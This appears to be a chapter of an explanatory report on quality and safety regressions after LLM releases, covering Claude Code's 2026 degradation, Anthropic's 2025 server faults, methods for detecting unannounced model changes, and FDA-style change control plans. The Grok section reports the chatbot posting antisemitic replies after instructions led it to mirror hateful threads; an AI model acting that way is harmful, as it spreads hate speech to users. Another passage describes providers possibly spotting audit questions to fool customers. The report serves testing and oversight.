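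The length limit was a prompt instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests with ablations, removing lines of the prompt one at a time to see what each does. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction. If that means three percentage points, and a tenth of tasks change result between versions, a paired test would need about 860 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Anthropic does not report the test's size or a confidence interval, and a single drop among many tests could be partly chance. But withdrawing one line was easy enough that waiting for certainty would have made little sense.

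Anthropic has since changed its release rules. More employees will use the exact public build. Every change to Claude Code's system prompt will go through a broad set of tests for each model, with ablations of each line. Any change that might trade away intelligence will also get a gradual rollout and a "soak period" of limited use before wider release. These rules would probably have caught the length limit, but they are less certain to catch another fault like the one in idle sessions, which was mostly invisible even in the public build. Withholding each change from its own random group of users would help more, because Anthropic could then estimate each change's effect while the others were live.

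InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes an outside analysis by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from reading code first to editing it first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Her findings fit Anthropic's explanation, though behaviour in saved sessions also depends on which tasks people were doing. InfoQ is too quick to treat one user's success in countering the length instructions as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis. The user's report was uncontrolled, and the same user claimed that the instructions were still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them.

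### Infrastructure faults in 2025

Anthropic had a similar problem the previous summer, with different causes. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes it to faults in the infrastructure that runs the models. On 5 August 2025, about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 started going to the wrong servers, which were set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread traffic across its servers made this far worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests were misrouted. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in this period had at least one message misrouted. Some were affected more than others because their later messages tended to go to the same server as their earlier ones.

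Two more faults appeared on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English replies. The other came from the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips, and sometimes made the system drop the most probable token. Engineers had exposed the compiler fault by removing a workaround from December 2024, because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

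Anthropic's tests missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Also, while misrouting affected 0.8% of requests, it could have lowered an overall success rate by at most 0.8 points, even if every affected reply had failed. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and they did not immediately connect the spike in complaints on 29 August to that day's traffic change.

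Requests through Amazon's and Google's platforms were mostly unaffected by the misrouting and completely unaffected by the corrupted characters, so Anthropic might have narrowed the search by comparing the platforms over time, or simply by comparing groups of servers. The company promised more sensitive tests and continuous testing of its live systems. Those measures suit server faults but could easily miss the problems of 2026, which arose in Claude Code and did not affect the API.

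### Grok's instructions

A change outside the model can affect safety as well as quality. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to code that feeds into Grok had unexpectedly brought back old instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The instructions were live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

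xAI used ablations to find the lines responsible. They told Grok to speak bluntly without worrying about offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, Grok then put engaging the user ahead of its core values and reinforced hate speech already in the thread. None of these lines asks for hatred, so a person reading them could easily let them through. A test in which Grok had to answer hateful threads would have been a better check.

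The cause is less settled than xAI's statement suggests, because xAI had made another change a few days earlier. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend the company told Grok in its public instructions to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". That instruction may have contributed. xAI's ablations could separate the effects of the two changes, but the statement as Engadget quotes it gives no rates of offensive replies with and without each line. xAI says it removed the old code and reworked the system, and it began publishing the new prompt.

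The incident also changed what Grok could find on the web. A week later, Willison (2025) relayed xAI's admission that Grok 4, when asked for its surname, had searched the internet and picked up the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI changed the prompt again. A test using web pages saved in June, before the incident, could not have shown that one version's output would become source material for another.

### Detecting unannounced changes from outside

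Customers of a model provider can't see its release log, so they can only send the same questions on different dates and compare the replies. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou did this with the March and June versions of GPT-4. In the paper's first version, accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of generated code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

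Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study confused behaviour with ability. Every number in the original test was prime, so a model that always answers "prime" scores 100% and one that always answers "not prime" scores zero, though neither can tell primes from other numbers. GPT-4 had mostly switched from the first habit to the second. The June version had also begun to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running as it stood but did not make it wrong. The objection defeats the claim that GPT-4 had become less capable, but for a company whose software broke because of the new marks, the change was still a regression.

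Later work mostly asks a narrower question, whether the replies on two dates come from the same distribution. *You've Changed* (2025) describes generating 2,000 fictional reviews with each OpenAI model and comparing features of the text. Such methods need a lot of output. The hourly monitoring that flagged 37 shifts at seven providers needs a single token. Chauvin and colleagues average the log probability of each possible first token on each date, written ā_k, and calculate

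S = (1/n) Σ_k |ā_k(date 1) − ā_k(date 2)|

over the n tokens that appear. They then shuffle the replies from both dates into two random groups many times. If the shuffled groups rarely differ by as much as S, the endpoint has probably changed. On deliberately altered copies of five small models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two rival methods. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, reveal log probabilities.

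*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement by searching for "border inputs", prompts on which two first tokens are almost tied. At a temperature of 0.01, two tied tokens each come up half the time. If a small change to the model raises one token's score by 0.05, its probability rises to 99.3%. The same change would have no visible effect on an ordinary prompt, where the top token leads by a full point. The method finds border inputs by sending random prompts three times each and keeping those that produce different tokens. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most commercial endpoints. If the model has not changed, a tied prompt has about a 1 in 500 chance of giving the same token ten times in a row.

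A customer may also want to know whether the provider is serving the model it advertises. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a provider could secretly substitute a cheaper model for some requests, or recognise test questions and send only those to the advertised model. Even a well-meant substitution could affect safety. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares the service with a reference copy of the advertised model, using prompts that look like ordinary traffic so that the provider can't single them out. The auditor must be able to run that copy, so the test doesn't work for models whose developers keep the weights secret.

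Such audits are complicated by the fact that honest providers run the same model on different hardware and software. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) designed a test that tolerates these differences. It kept false alarms within the intended limit on all 26 honest endpoints tested, and it needed only a few hundred requests, costing cents, to detect a provider that substituted another model 10% of the time. Even if those 26 were a random sample, the test could exceed that limit on up to about 11% of honest endpoints.

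Frequent checks need a strict threshold. An hourly test at the usual 5% level would raise about 438 false alarms a year, while a threshold of one in 100,000 would raise roughly one every 11 years. Even a real alarm doesn't show whether the model got better or worse, so the shop should then rerun its own test cases. Tests can also miss rare faults. When 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers in August 2025, ten test requests had only about an 8% chance of including a misrouted one. In the spring of 2026, no test of Anthropic's API could have detected the changes to Claude Code.

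### Which changes call for which tests

Rerunning every test after every change would be slow, but deciding case by case which tests to rerun makes it easy for a hurried team to skip inconvenient ones. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more disciplined arrangement for medical devices that use AI. The manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application for each.

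The current edition is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the agency issued in August of that year. It keeps the structure of the December 2024 edition, in which FDA sets out three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker plans.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will develop, test and introduce them. It covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures, and it links each planned change to its tests.
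- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will reduce the risks.

The guidance is not legally binding. Even with a plan, some modifications still require a new submission, according to Brown and Szewczyk (2025) in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. For devices built on generative AI, the agency may also require a plan for monitoring performance after release, according to FDA slides.

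The shop needs no permission from the FDA, but it could write its own plan while no release is pending.

| Change | Tests to repeat before release |
|---|---|
| New or revised help page | Cases on that subject, including ones the page should not affect |
| New wording in the prompt | All stored cases, safety cases and refusals, with an ablation of each new line |
| Different reasoning effort or other setting | All stored cases several times each, with speed and results on hard cases reported separately |
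| New model | All of the above, a replay of recent conversations, a fresh check of the grader, then an A/B test |
| Power to issue refunds without approval | Everything required for a new model, plus stress tests with simulated tools and a new decision on the safety margins |
| Unannounced change at the provider | All stored cases and safety cases, at once |

Each row should also name the guardrail metrics to watch afterwards and the result that would trigger a rollback. Any change that doesn't fit a row should go to the people responsible for product safety.

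A plan like this covers only changes that somebody knows about. Nobody at xAI meant to alter Grok's instructions on 7 July, so a rule about prompt edits might never have been applied. The shop can guard against this by recording the complete text and settings that its software sends to the model, and comparing them automatically with the approved version before and after every release. Any unexplained difference should trigger the tests for a new prompt. The Claude Code team planned its change but built it wrongly, so the tests have to run on the finished product, including sessions left idle for an hour.

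### What incident reports leave out

Much of the public evidence about failures after release comes from the companies responsible. Their accounts are valuable because only insiders can run the ablations and read the code. But a company decides which incidents to explain and how. Anthropic said it cleared old reasoning to reduce delays. One commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected it did so to save money, and outsiders can't check. Sometimes the company isn't sure either. In September 2025, Anthropic could not reproduce the compiler fault on Sonnet 4 and undid the change there as a precaution.

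Incident reports also leave out changes that went well. Anthropic's two accounts describe six problems. If the company made 60 comparable changes over the same period, one in ten went wrong, but if it made 6,000, one in a thousand did. Incident reports don't list the faults that reviewers stopped either, so we can't judge code review by the clearing fault, which got past every review. A company could supply the missing figures by publishing a log of all its changes, with the test results for each change and whether it later had to be undone.

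Failures that nobody noticed are harder to count. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all learned of problems from behaviour that users could see and complain about. The kettle's owner politely accepted a wrong refusal, so her case would not appear among the complaints. If only one in 50 customers in her position complains, five complaints a week mean about 250 wrong refusals. The shop can look for the unreported ones by phoning a random sample of customers whose cases the assistant marked as solved.

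Two independent searches allow a rough estimate of what both have missed. Suppose complaints uncover 12 faults in a year, a random audit uncovers 10, and six appear on both lists. The audit found half of the faults that customers had reported, so it probably found about half of all faults, which puts the total at

12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

The two searches found 16 different faults, leaving about four undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both searches tend to find the obvious faults. The shop can also test its monitoring by planting faults in a copy of the system that no customer uses. If it plants 20, including a prompt missing the rule on faulty goods, and the monitoring catches 12, the shop should expect to miss a good share of real faults of the same kinds.
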